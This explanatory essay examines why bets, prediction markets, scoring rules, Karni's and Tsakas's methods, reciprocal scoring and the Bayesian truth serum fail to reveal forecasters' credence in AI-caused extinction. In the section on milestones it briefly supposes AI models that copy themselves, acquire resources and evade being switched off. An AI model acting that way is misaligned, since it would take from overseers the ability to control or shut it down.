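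Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI will mostly enrich wealthy households, who save much of what they gain and so push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) looks at 17 releases and proposes that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. By its estimate, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by 0.7 percentage points. If AI does make the government a safer borrower, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

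In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fall around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. An investor might think open models are more dangerous, or that they will spread growth more widely, and under the equation either belief would raise yields.

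Andrews and Farboodi found one way to isolate extreme outcomes. They compared two government bonds that pay out on the same date, one adjusted for inflation and one not. Suppose the first costs $60 and the second $50. If greater fear of extinction before that date lowers both prices by 10%, to $54 and $45, the first bond still costs 1.2 times as much as the second. Extinction would make both bonds worthless, so a change in its probability can't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio moved around AI releases for bonds with nine or more years to run, so investors must have changed their minds about something in the futures where money still matters, such as inflation. They may also have changed their minds about extinction, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

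## Why odds in money mix belief with the worth of money

The amount a bettor will stake on an outcome depends both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much a dollar would be worth to her if it happened. An observer could not separate the two even with a complete list of the bets she would accept. This makes it much harder to correct her odds for the worth of money than for her interest rate, her risk of default or even her impatience, which an observer who knew enough about her finances could estimate.

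This problem is called state-dependent utility. It is why the expert on a foreign election did not bet on the candidate she dreaded, and it affects every method that infers beliefs from choices about money.

### What the accepted odds measure

Suppose a forecaster with credence p in some event stakes L dollars to win G dollars if it happens. Let w be what an extra dollar is worth to her if the event happens, and v what it is worth if it does not. She breaks even when pwG equals (1 − p)vL, so

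L/G = p/(1 − p) × w/v.

So the odds she accepts, L to G, equal her odds of belief times the ratio of money's worth in the two outcomes. (The stakes have to be small enough not to change w and v themselves.)

An observer sees only the accepted odds. If she accepts 3 to 17, her credence could be almost anything:

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it does not | Credence behind odds of 3 to 17 |
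|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 1.7% |
| Twice as much | 8% |
| The same | 15% |
| Half as much | 26% |
| A tenth as much | 64% |
| A hundredth as much | 95% |

Money is worth nothing to her after extinction, so w is zero. The odds she accepts are then zero whether her credence in extinction is 1% or 99%.

Paying a person with a scoring rule doesn't separate her belief from the worth of money. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that under the quadratic scoring rule, the odds she reports are the odds she believes multiplied by the ratio of what money is worth to her if the event happens to what it is worth if it doesn't. This holds even if she doesn't mind risk. Almost all the standard methods, including reference lotteries, amount to a choice between bets and have the same fault.

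*Coherent Decision Analysis with Inseparable Probabilities and Utilities* (1995) similarly concludes that a person's small gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the worth of money to that person. It adds that these distorted probabilities are still enough to find the person's own best decision, because that decision depends only on the product of probability and worth. This helps a forecaster who is managing her savings, but not a funder who wants to use her credence in his own decision.

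### Aumann's letter to Savage

The best-known example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. Baccelli develops it as the story of a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Because he is a surgeon, she asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks of her chances by offering him bets.

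A man whose wife is about to have an operation may think she is as likely to die as to survive. If her death would devastate him so completely that no sum of money could matter afterwards, he will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if she dies. A theorist who measures his beliefs by his bets will conclude that he is certain she will survive. If he would instead carry on but enjoy everything half as much, he will stake at most $1 to win $2 on her death, and the theorist will take his credence that she will die to be one third instead of one half.

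Baccelli also describes a husband who would become more cautious about money if his wife died. He values a prize of x dollars at x if she lives, but only at the square root of x if she dies. Suppose he can choose between a ticket that pays if she dies, which he thinks is 50% likely, and a ticket that pays if some other event happens, which he thinks is 10% likely and which can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, he prefers the ticket on the other event, which is worth 10 to him, over the ticket on her death, which is worth 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers the ticket on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. Changing the prize doesn't change how likely her death is, so an observer who saw both choices would know that something besides belief was affecting them.

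Neither the devastated husband nor the one who would enjoy everything half as much gives such a warning, because their bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistent preferences.

Savage's answer was to describe the outcomes more fully. Mr. Smith would choose between packages such as "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than sums such as $50. The worth of a package doesn't depend on what else happens, because the package already includes it. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires Mr. Smith to rank impossible options, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The equivalent for extinction would be a ticket that delivers $100 and humanity's survival if humanity dies out.

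Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Dollars and yen

Using a prize whose worth doesn't depend on the outcome could solve the problem, but we can't identify such a prize from a person's bets. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed why in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow. A woman can have one of three tickets, each of which pays $1 at a different one of these rates, and she doesn't care which ticket she gets. If a dollar is worth the same to her at all three rates, she must think each rate has a probability of one third.

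But the same tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same to her at all three rates, she must think the larger payments less likely:

| Exchange rate | Probability if dollars keep their worth | Probability if yen keep their worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 33.3% | 40.5% |
| 125 yen | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| 150 yen | 33.3% | 27.0% |

Dollars and yen can't both keep the same worth across outcomes if the exchange rate depends on the outcome. Two sets of probabilities can therefore explain a bettor's choices, one assuming that dollars keep their worth and the other that yen do. Someone in Chicago might reasonably count in dollars and someone in Osaka in yen, but both sets predict exactly the same choices, so offering the bettor more betting tickets would not reveal which set describes her beliefs.

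If any set of probabilities and worths of money explains a person's bets, we can multiply the probability of one outcome by ten, divide the worth of money in that outcome by ten, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new set explains her bets equally well. Her preferences over bets therefore determine only which outcomes have probability zero. The other outcomes could have any positive probabilities that add up to 1.

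Baccelli points out that a person may not care what a betting ticket pays in some outcome either because she thinks the outcome is impossible or because she would have no use for money if it happened. Her bets would be the same in both cases, so we can't learn from her bets on extinction whether she thinks it is possible.

*The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011), by the same three statisticians, examines how the unit used to settle losses affects the ranking of decisions. People who bet on AI could likewise fix the repayment in dollars, in goods or as a share of income, and the same behavior would imply a different probability under each choice.

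### Stakes the bettor already has

Money can also be worth less to a bettor in one outcome than in another because she will be richer in it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. She owns shares in AI companies, so she will have $400,000 if it arrives and $100,000 if it doesn't. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her if AGI arrives. Her 20% credence corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, but she accepts only 1 to 16, which would suggest a credence of about 6% if taken as a measure of her belief.

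In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted 1999), Kadane and Robert Winkler compared three ways to measure a person's credence in an event: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. All three recover her credence if her satisfaction rises in direct proportion to money. Otherwise, they work only if she has no other stake in the event, and scoring rules and promissory notes also require very small payments.

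Their most extreme results came from a market in equilibrium, and the formula for accepted odds may explain why. Suppose a woman has $100,000, her satisfaction is logarithmic in her wealth, and she gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance. If the market charges $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, she will buy about 1,100 tickets. She will then have about $200,000 if AGI arrives and $89,000 if it doesn't, so a dollar is worth less than half as much to her if it arrives. Another ticket is now worth exactly $10 to her, and anyone who uses small bets to measure her credence will get the market's 10% rather than her 20%.

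We could correct for the shares or the tickets if we knew about them. But people who work on AI also have careers, friendships and reputations that depend on how AI turns out, and financial records don't show how much those are worth to them.

### A prepaid bet with three outcomes

A prepaid bet avoids this problem for the money the pessimist receives, but not for the money she may have to repay. The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, but she may expect AI to make everyone rich if it doesn't kill them, which would make the dollars she repays worth less to her.

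Suppose she gives extinction a 10% chance, ordinary survival 40% and abundance created by AI 50%. In the abundant future a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her as it is now, because she already has most of what she wants. She receives $100 today and repays R dollars if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when

(0.40 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.1) × R = $100,

so R is about $222. An observer who applied the simple formula would calculate 1 − 100/222, or 55%, and report that as her credence in extinction. Only 10 of those 55 points come from extinction. The other 45 come from abundance, which has a 50% chance of making nine tenths of the repayment's worth disappear.

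People with very different beliefs would break even on the same terms:

| Extinction | Ordinary survival | Abundance | Break-even repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0% | $222 |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | $222 |
| 0% | 39% | 61% | $222 |

The person in the last row is certain that humanity will survive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found the same ambiguity in interest rates, which rise in their model whether investors expect human extinction or much greater wealth.

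The problem remains when we consider the optimist's side of the bet. Suppose he rules out extinction but agrees with the woman in the middle row that abundance has a 50% chance and that a dollar would then be worth a tenth of its current value to him. He would need a repayment of at least $182 to pay $100 now. They could therefore agree on Caplan's usual terms of $100 against $200, and both would expect to gain. We would conclude from those terms that her credence in extinction was at least 50%, when it was 10%.

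The size of the error depends on what the pessimist expects from AI if it doesn't kill everyone. Colbourn gave a 90% chance of doom if AGI came. If he put doom before the due date at 50%, that implies only about a 6% chance of AGI arriving by then and turning out well, and the prospect of abundance would add about five percentage points to the probability of doom inferred from his bet. But someone who was sure that AGI would arrive in time, and gave it a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of producing abundance, would appear from their bet to put extinction at more than 91%.

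Money could also become more valuable to her. Suppose she gives extinction 10% and divides the rest equally between ordinary survival and a future in which AI takes her job and a dollar is worth three times as much to her. She would then repay no more than $56 for each $100 she received. The simple formula turns this into a credence of −80%. The error is obvious here because a credence can't be negative, but if she also expected some abundance, the errors could cancel out and produce a credence that looked reasonable.

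### Changing what the bettors pay in

The published prepaid bets adjust the repayment for inflation, but this ensures only that it buys the same goods. If AI makes the pessimist ten times richer, those goods will matter less to her, even if the price index is perfect. The example's figure of a tenth already refers to inflation-adjusted dollars, so adjusting for inflation doesn't change the 55%.

She could instead repay a share of her spending. Suppose she receives 1% of what she spends in a year and promises a percentage of whatever she spends in the year the debt falls due. If her satisfaction is logarithmic in her spending, giving up 1% lowers it by the same amount whether she is rich or poor. With a 10% credence in extinction, she would break even at a repayment of about 1.11%, and the simple formula would correctly give 10%.

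This inference is very sensitive to its assumption that satisfaction is logarithmic, which means that σ, the preference for steady spending in the Ramsey rule, is 1. If σ is 2, giving up 1% hurts someone ten times richer only a tenth as much, and the formula gives 55% again. So the observer needs to know her σ to use the correction.

The bettors could also avoid money altogether, but the worth of other stakes depends on the outcome too. How much it depends is mostly guesswork, since nobody has lived through the outcomes in question:

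- If AI can do research better than people, the working hours that Kokotajlo offered to repay later may be worth almost nothing to whoever receives them, although they cost him as much as before. An optimist who expected this might refuse the trade even if he were certain of survival.
- A pessimist who stakes her reputation loses nothing after extinction, because nobody is left to think badly of her. If humanity survives, her loss depends on how. People may mock her if AI proves harmless, but praise her if governments avoid disaster by following her advice.
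- Grilo intended his winnings for animal welfare. If AI produced meat so cheaply that farms closed, €20,000 for an animal charity would do much less good than in an ordinary future. PauseAI's donations have the opposite pattern, since they do the most good if AI really is dangerous and a pause could prevent the harm. Their worth to a donor therefore depends partly on the belief that the bet is supposed to measure.

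A bettor might still prefer one of these stakes for practical reasons. An observer would have to estimate its worth in each outcome, as with money, but would probably have less evidence for the estimate.

### Karni's methods

The odds a person accepts combine their belief with what the money is worth to them, so another approach is to measure that worth separately and divide it out. The economist Edi Karni has worked on ways to do this since the 1980s.

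One of Karni's methods, from 1999, uses enormous stakes. The method assumes that money can make a person only so satisfied or so miserable, and that these limits are the same in both outcomes. A large enough prize takes her close to the upper limit and a large enough loss takes her close to the lower one, however much she had before. As the stakes grow, her shares and other investments affect her odds less, and the odds approach her credence. Tsakas objects that this needs either extreme payments or hypothetical ones, as Karni acknowledged. The method would also fail for extinction, because a billion dollars would then be worth no more to her than one dollar.

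Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a different method for people with hidden financial stakes. The researcher first works out what a person already stands to gain or lose in each outcome, then uses ordinary bets and adjusts for those stakes. This would suit the investor with AI shares, but not Mr. Smith, because his loss if his wife dies is not financial.

The method that Baccelli examines most closely comes from Karni and David Schmeidler, and it adds questions about imaginary lotteries. For the woman who expects abundance, it would go like this:

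1. A researcher finds out what she would pay today for two tickets. One pays $1 if humanity survives in the ordinary way and the other pays $1 if AI creates abundance. She offers 40 cents and 5 cents. Each price is her credence multiplied by the worth of a dollar.
2. He asks her to imagine that a coin toss will decide between ordinary survival and abundance. Would she rather have an extra dollar in the ordinary future or an extra ten dollars in the abundant one? She doesn't care, so a dollar must be worth a tenth as much to her in the abundant future. Her own forecast doesn't affect this answer, because the question fixes the chances.
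3. He checks that her attitudes to money within each future are the same in the imaginary lotteries as in the real bets. If they aren't, the method stops here.
4. He divides each price by the worth of a dollar. The results are 40 and 50, so her credences in ordinary survival and abundance are in the ratio 4 to 5.

The theorem establishes nothing beyond this ratio if money is worth nothing after extinction. Her answers about imaginary lotteries can show that she ignores extinction tickets because she would have no use for the money, not because she thinks extinction is impossible. Baccelli calls this major progress on the case of the devastated husband, but we still don't learn what probability he gives to his wife's death.

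We might also infer the woman's credence in extinction, although this step is not part of Karni and Schmeidler's result. She paid for her tickets with today's money, so if we ignore interest, the 40 and 50 are percentages. They leave 10% for extinction, which is correct. However, any error in the earlier estimates changes this remainder. If she had misjudged a dollar in the abundant future as worth 0.09 instead of 0.1, we would calculate her credence in abundance as about 56% and in extinction as 4%. With 0.12, the figure for extinction would be 18%. Few people could say whether money in a world transformed by AI would be worth 9% or 12% of what it is worth now.

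Baccelli also emphasizes that the method no longer relies on choices alone. Mr. Smith can't choose between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "nothing and the operation has failed"; he can only report which he would prefer. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must accept some preferences that nobody could observe as choices. If he is right, we have to rely on people's reports of their preferences if we want to measure their beliefs without simply asking what they believe.

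We might still prefer to infer a forecaster's probability from her answers about money rather than ask for it directly. A forecaster who wants to exaggerate the danger from AI can easily state a higher probability, but she may not see how her answer about the value of dollars in an abundant future will affect the result. That advantage would disappear once people learned how the method worked.

### Tsakas's proxy method

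Tsakas tries to recover beliefs from ordinary bets by having people bet on a second fact related to the first. He calls this fact a proxy. His example is a woman whose husband is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological condition. She would enjoy money much more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. Doctors then enroll him in a drug trial without telling her whether he received the drug or a placebo. (Tsakas made up the numbers to show how the method works.)

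1. She knows that her husband had a 50% chance of receiving the drug.
2. A researcher asks her how likely it is that he received the drug, supposing that he recovers. She says 80%. The researcher will pay her for accuracy only if he does recover.
3. The researcher asks the same question, supposing that he stays paralyzed. She says 40%, and will receive payment for this answer only if he does stay paralyzed.
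4. Her two answers have to average out to the known 50%. If q is her probability that he recovers, then 0.80q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.50, so q is 25%.
5. That 25% includes the possible help from the drug. She thinks that he will recover on the placebo with probability 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, and the placebo itself has a 50% chance. Her credence that he will recover without the drug is therefore 5/50, or 10%.

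The method works because each payment depends on whether her husband got the drug or the placebo, not on whether he recovers. Money is worth much more to her if he recovers than if he stays paralyzed, but within each outcome it is worth the same whichever treatment he had. Each answer therefore reveals a belief undistorted by the changing value of money, and the known 50% chance that he got the drug connects the answers.

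The correction can be very large. In the same example, she is just barely willing to buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, she would be giving him a 90% chance of recovery. If her real credence in his recovery is 10%, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he stays paralyzed.

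Tsakas's result depends on four assumptions. First, once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This would be false if the drug had serious side effects. Second, learning that he had the placebo doesn't change her original belief. Third, she accepts the 50%. Fourth, she thinks the drug affects his chances of recovery. A researcher can use her answers to test the fourth assumption if the first holds, but has to justify the other three by common sense.

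When no suitable trial exists, Tsakas suggests building a proxy from experts' predictions and random noise. A researcher could do this for the arrival of AGI by 2043, which might make a forecaster much richer or poorer. The researcher shows her a prediction that AGI will arrive by then, and tells her there is a 50% chance that it came from an expert and that otherwise it was drawn at random. Suppose she says the chance that it came from an expert is 60% if AGI does arrive and 47.5% if it doesn't. The same calculation gives her a credence of 16% in AGI by 2043, before she takes the prediction into account.

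This is clever, but small mistakes in her answers can change the result a lot. If she had said 48.5% instead of 47.5%, the result would have been about 10% instead of 16%. Many people find it difficult to reason about hypotheticals, and Tsakas leaves such practical problems for others. A proxy more strongly connected to AGI would make the result less sensitive, but everyone must already know the proxy's chances.

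### The proxy method and extinction

Tsakas doesn't discuss extinction. To apply his method to it, the researcher would show the forecaster a prediction of extinction and ask her how likely it is that a real expert made it, supposing that humanity does go extinct. He could pay her for this answer only after extinction, so the payment would give her no reason to answer carefully or honestly.

This conflicts with his theory's explicit condition that the person care about what she receives in every possible outcome. In a footnote he explains how to drop the condition, but the revised method covers only the outcomes in which she does care. It could help us measure how she divides her credence between ordinary survival and abundance, since a dollar worth a tenth as much is still worth something and the researcher could multiply the payment by ten, but we couldn't use it to measure her credence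 in extinction.

Paying her in advance wouldn't fix this, because the researcher has to reward a good answer more than a bad one, and before extinction he doesn't know which she has given. If he reveals early whether an expert made the prediction, he can pay her while she is alive, but he still doesn't know whether humanity will go extinct. He could pay her for that answer only if humanity survives, which would give her a reason to answer as if it will.

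Bets that pay only if humanity survives can still reveal something about the risk of extinction, although this goes beyond Tsakas's paper. Suppose a company tosses a coin to choose between two designs for a powerful AI and keeps the result secret until 2040. A forecaster bets now on which design was chosen, and collects in 2040 if she is right and humanity has survived. If she thinks the designs are equally safe, she will give each 50%. If she gives one only 48%, she thinks humanity's chance of surviving it is 48/52, or about 92%, of its chance of surviving the other. The chance of surviving the other can't exceed 100%, so she must think the riskier design has at least about an 8% chance of causing extinction.

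Her credence could also be far higher, because survival chances of 46% and 50% have the same ratio as 92% and 100%. The calculation also assumes that, if humanity survives, money is worth the same to her under both designs. And it would be hard to find a company willing to choose its design by flipping a coin, or a forecaster who thought it should.

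## Replacing the outcome with earlier events or other forecasters' answers

Tsakas's method fails for extinction because its payments still depend on whether humanity dies out. A sponsor can avoid this by rewarding forecasters for predicting something people will be alive to check, such as an event that would come before any extinction, or other forecasters' answers. A forecaster can then collect any money she earns, even if she predicts extinction. But her reward is only as good a guide to extinction as the earlier event or the other forecasters' answers are.

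### Bets on milestones

Bets on what AI will do in the next few years mostly settle like ordinary bets. Metaculus runs a series of questions on Caplan's public bets, including one about explosive economic growth from AI, which people can settle using growth figures. In an online discussion of bets on doom, one participant offered to bet that AI would kill more than 0.001 people per 100,000 by 2050, or about 80 people in a world of 8 billion.

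Someone could expect those 80 deaths and see no risk of extinction. To work out a forecaster's probability of extinction from her probability of a milestone, we also need to know how likely she thinks extinction is if the milestone happens and if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction this century also gives some alarming advance a 20% chance by 2030. She puts extinction at 40% if the advance happens and 8.75% if it doesn't, which gives her overall 15% (0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 8.75%). A bet on the advance can reveal only the 20%. A sceptic who also gives the advance a 20% chance, but puts extinction at 0.1% whether or not it happens, would accept the same odds.

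The Forecasting Research Institute looked for better milestones. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the project in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and some at about 0.1%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They forecast the answers to short-term questions and stated how each possible answer would change their estimate of the risk. The best of these questions was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

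The two groups already agreed about one major milestone. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. They had little to bet on there, even though the worried group's estimate of the risk was 250 times the sceptics' estimate.

Another milestone, more closely connected to the risk, was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. The milestone would be strong evidence to both groups if it happened, but until then a bet on it would mostly show that they disagreed about how likely it was.

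### Bets on protective laws

A pessimist can also bet on an event that would make her more likely to be alive to collect. One proposal from the same online discussion is to bet that protective measures will be adopted, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. Unlike a bet on extinction, which pays when she is dead, a bet on a moratorium pays in the future where she thinks she has the best chance of living.

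Suppose a bettor gives a moratorium a 10% chance. She thinks she has a 90% chance of living to spend her money if it passes and a 45% chance if it fails, for an overall chance of 49.5%. A ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes gives her a 9% chance of $100 she can use, while $100 in savings gives her a 49.5% chance. The ticket is therefore worth 9/49.5 of $100 in savings, or about $18.

Someone who agrees that the moratorium has a 10% chance, but sees no danger from AI, would value the ticket at $10. The two could trade at $14 and both expect to gain. So the pessimist can bet with anyone who thinks the law will probably fail, and doesn't need an opponent who is confident about extinction and willing to trust her for years.

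An observer who knew that she gave the moratorium a 10% chance could work out from the $18 price that she expects it to double her chance of survival. But he couldn't work out the chance of survival itself, because she would pay the same whether the moratorium raised it from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Without knowing the 10%, he might reasonably conclude that she gave the moratorium an 18% chance.

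Another problem with the proposal is that her stake is locked up until the bet settles. The $18 figure holds only if she would otherwise have saved the money. If she would have spent it today, the ticket is worth only $9 to her. That is less than it is worth to the person who sees no danger, so the two have no reason to trade. A campaigner who bets also can't spend that money on getting the law passed.

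Her stake also becomes a reward for blocking the law. If she bets $100 that a moratorium will pass, whoever takes the other side wins $100 if it fails. The bet also gives her a reason to help it pass, but she presumably wanted that anyway. A $100 bet is too small to motivate anyone to influence a national law, but with millions at stake, a company could bet against the moratorium and spend part of its expected winnings on lobbyists.

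One participant in the discussion doubted that a pessimist would know which side to take. Money for reducing the risk might do little good if excellent laws passed, because humanity would then be fairly safe, or if nothing came close to passing, because humanity would be doomed. It would do the most good if decent laws narrowly passed or narrowly failed. This matters much less to someone who wants to spend her winnings on herself rather than on AI safety, since she would be alive to spend them if strong laws passed.

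The bet could also make the market less useful to others, such as legislators who consult it. If many pessimists pay $18 for tickets that they think have a 10% chance of winning, the price will partly reflect their fear of AI and overstate how likely the law is to pass.

### Prices in a market on extinction

A prediction market usually sells Yes and No shares on whether an event will happen. A Yes share pays $1 if it does, a No share pays $1 if it doesn't, and the two together cost about $1. Traders tend to read the price of a Yes share as the probability of the event.

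Like the $100 extinction ticket, a Yes share in a market on human extinction by 2100 can never pay anyone. Even traders who gave extinction a 15% chance would rather own No shares, so the price of Yes would fall far below 15% of the payout. A trader might still buy Yes, hoping to resell it for more if other people became more frightened. But the next owner would also have to resell it to make money, and the last owner would get nothing.

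The price of Yes may not fall to zero, because somebody has to tie up money to push it down. A trader who thinks Yes is too expensive buys No. If Yes costs one cent, No costs 99 cents, and he would have to wait until 2100 to make one cent. At 3% interest, $1 due in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today. So even someone certain that humanity will survive should pay no more than 11 cents for No, and has no reason to push the price of Yes below 89 cents.

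This effect showed up in a market on the return of Jesus Christ. In spring 2025, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet with cryptocurrency, were paying about three cents for a share that would pay $1 if he returned by the end of the year. Taken literally, the price meant a 3% chance that he would. But a No share bought at 97 cents would earn only about 3% by December, roughly the same as safe government debt, so people who were sure he wouldn't return had little reason to correct the price.

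That explains why few people sold, but not why anyone bought. Buyers may have been betting that other traders would need cash. Later in the year, people holding No shares might sell them at a discount to free up money for livelier markets. The price of Yes would then rise, and someone who had bought at three cents might sell at five without holding any view on the Second Coming. Sincere believers had less reason to buy because, like Camping's followers, they would expect to have little use for the winnings.

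Long-dated markets on milestones have the same defect. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 16 years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A Yes share is worth about 11 cents to him and a No share about 43 cents. At any Yes price between 11 and 57 cents, he does best to buy neither, so a price of 50% could persist even if everyone shared his view. An exchange could fix most of this by paying interest on traders' stakes. In a market on extinction, interest would remove the deterrent to buying No that holds the price up, but the price would still be pushed down because Yes holders could not collect if they won.

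### Reciprocal scoring

A sponsor can get rid of the event altogether and compare forecasters with one another. In the method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*, each forecaster tries to predict what other good forecasters will predict. For the chance of extinction by 2100, it would work as follows:

1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
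2. Everyone researches the question and reports a probability.
3. The organizer finds the median answer in each group.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer she came to the median of the other group.

Suppose the payment is $100 minus 50 cents for each squared percentage point of error. If the other group's median is 6%, a forecaster who reported 8% receives $98 and one who reported 16% receives $50. The organizer can pay them the same day.

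The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to aim for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate choose because they expect the others to choose it too. If everyone expects the rest to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may agree on a number that none of them has worked out carefully. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they have settled on any of these, none of them can gain by being the only one to change their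 answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer as she does, they can win only by doing the work themselves.

The second assumption is the doubtful one for extinction. A forecaster who believes the probability is 15% but expects the other group's median to be 4% would expect to receive $39.50 for reporting her belief and $100 for reporting 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that she has no reason to expect a biased answer from people with excellent records. This is reasonable for questions on which good forecasters usually agree. But she knows they disagree about extinction, since the experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave much higher figures than the superforecasters. Her best report therefore depends on who is in the other group.

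Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group has missed it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Organizers can discourage collusion by keeping the teams anonymous, and can discourage laziness by requiring everyone to take part in their team's discussion.

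### How well reciprocal scoring has worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 bonuses for coming closest to the outcomes, and another for coming closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told a control group that its winners would be drawn at random.

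People predicting the superforecasters' answers did about as well as people predicting the outcomes. Compared with the control group's, their typical errors were 0.18 standard deviations smaller, and those of people predicting the outcomes were 0.19 smaller. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people thought possible, people predicting the outcomes did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

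The experiment shows that people try harder when they expect to be compared with good forecasters. We can learn less from it about extinction, because the organizers had promised the superforecasters on the panel prizes for predicting the real outcomes. Participants were therefore trying to match the answers of people who had a reason to be accurate. Rewarding the panel this way wouldn't work for extinction, so each group would be trying to match the other's answers. The ten questions were also about ordinary quantities less than a month ahead, on which well-informed people tend to agree.

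A second study came closer to testing questions that can never be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 sets of policies. Nobody will ever observe what would have happened under most of those sets. The teams had not communicated, but they ranked the sets very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

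But the teams could agree and still be wrong. People eventually learned how many Americans died without the extra policies. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. An organizer with only the teams' answers would have had no warning of these errors. The forecasters' ranges were better, since the 2020 total was near their 75th percentile.

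Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. That is a small difference for a death toll, and for the probability of extinction too if it meant reporting 13% instead of 15%. But a forecaster whose estimate was ten times higher than her colleagues' would have a much stronger reason to hide it.

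Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, as a supplement to scoring against real outcomes. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts for the next one to five years would be very valuable because so many lives are at stake. This is a good argument for using reciprocal scoring to choose between policies, but a much weaker one for treating the resulting number as the probability of extinction.

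### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalizes people for honestly reporting an opinion they know is unusual. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a payment formula that rewards such honesty in surveys whose answers can't be checked.

Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how others will answer it. Prelec's formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing extinction this century. If 30% answer "yes", but the average prediction was 20%, everyone who answered "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Everyone who answered "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions.) A second part of the payment rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

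This favors honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the share of people who privately think yes is either 20% or 40%, with equal probability. Someone who thinks yes herself has a reason to lean toward 40%, and should predict about 33%. Someone who thinks no should predict about 29%. The person who thinks yes therefore expects yes to be more common than the average prediction, and the person who thinks no expects the same of no. In a large survey where everyone else is honest, and each point of score is worth $100, they can expect the following from the first part of the payment:

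| Private opinion | Expected payment for answering yes | Expected payment for answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $5.40 | −$5.55 |
| No | −$10.37 | $0.97 |

Both do best by telling the truth, and the person who thinks yes does so even though she expects to be in the minority.

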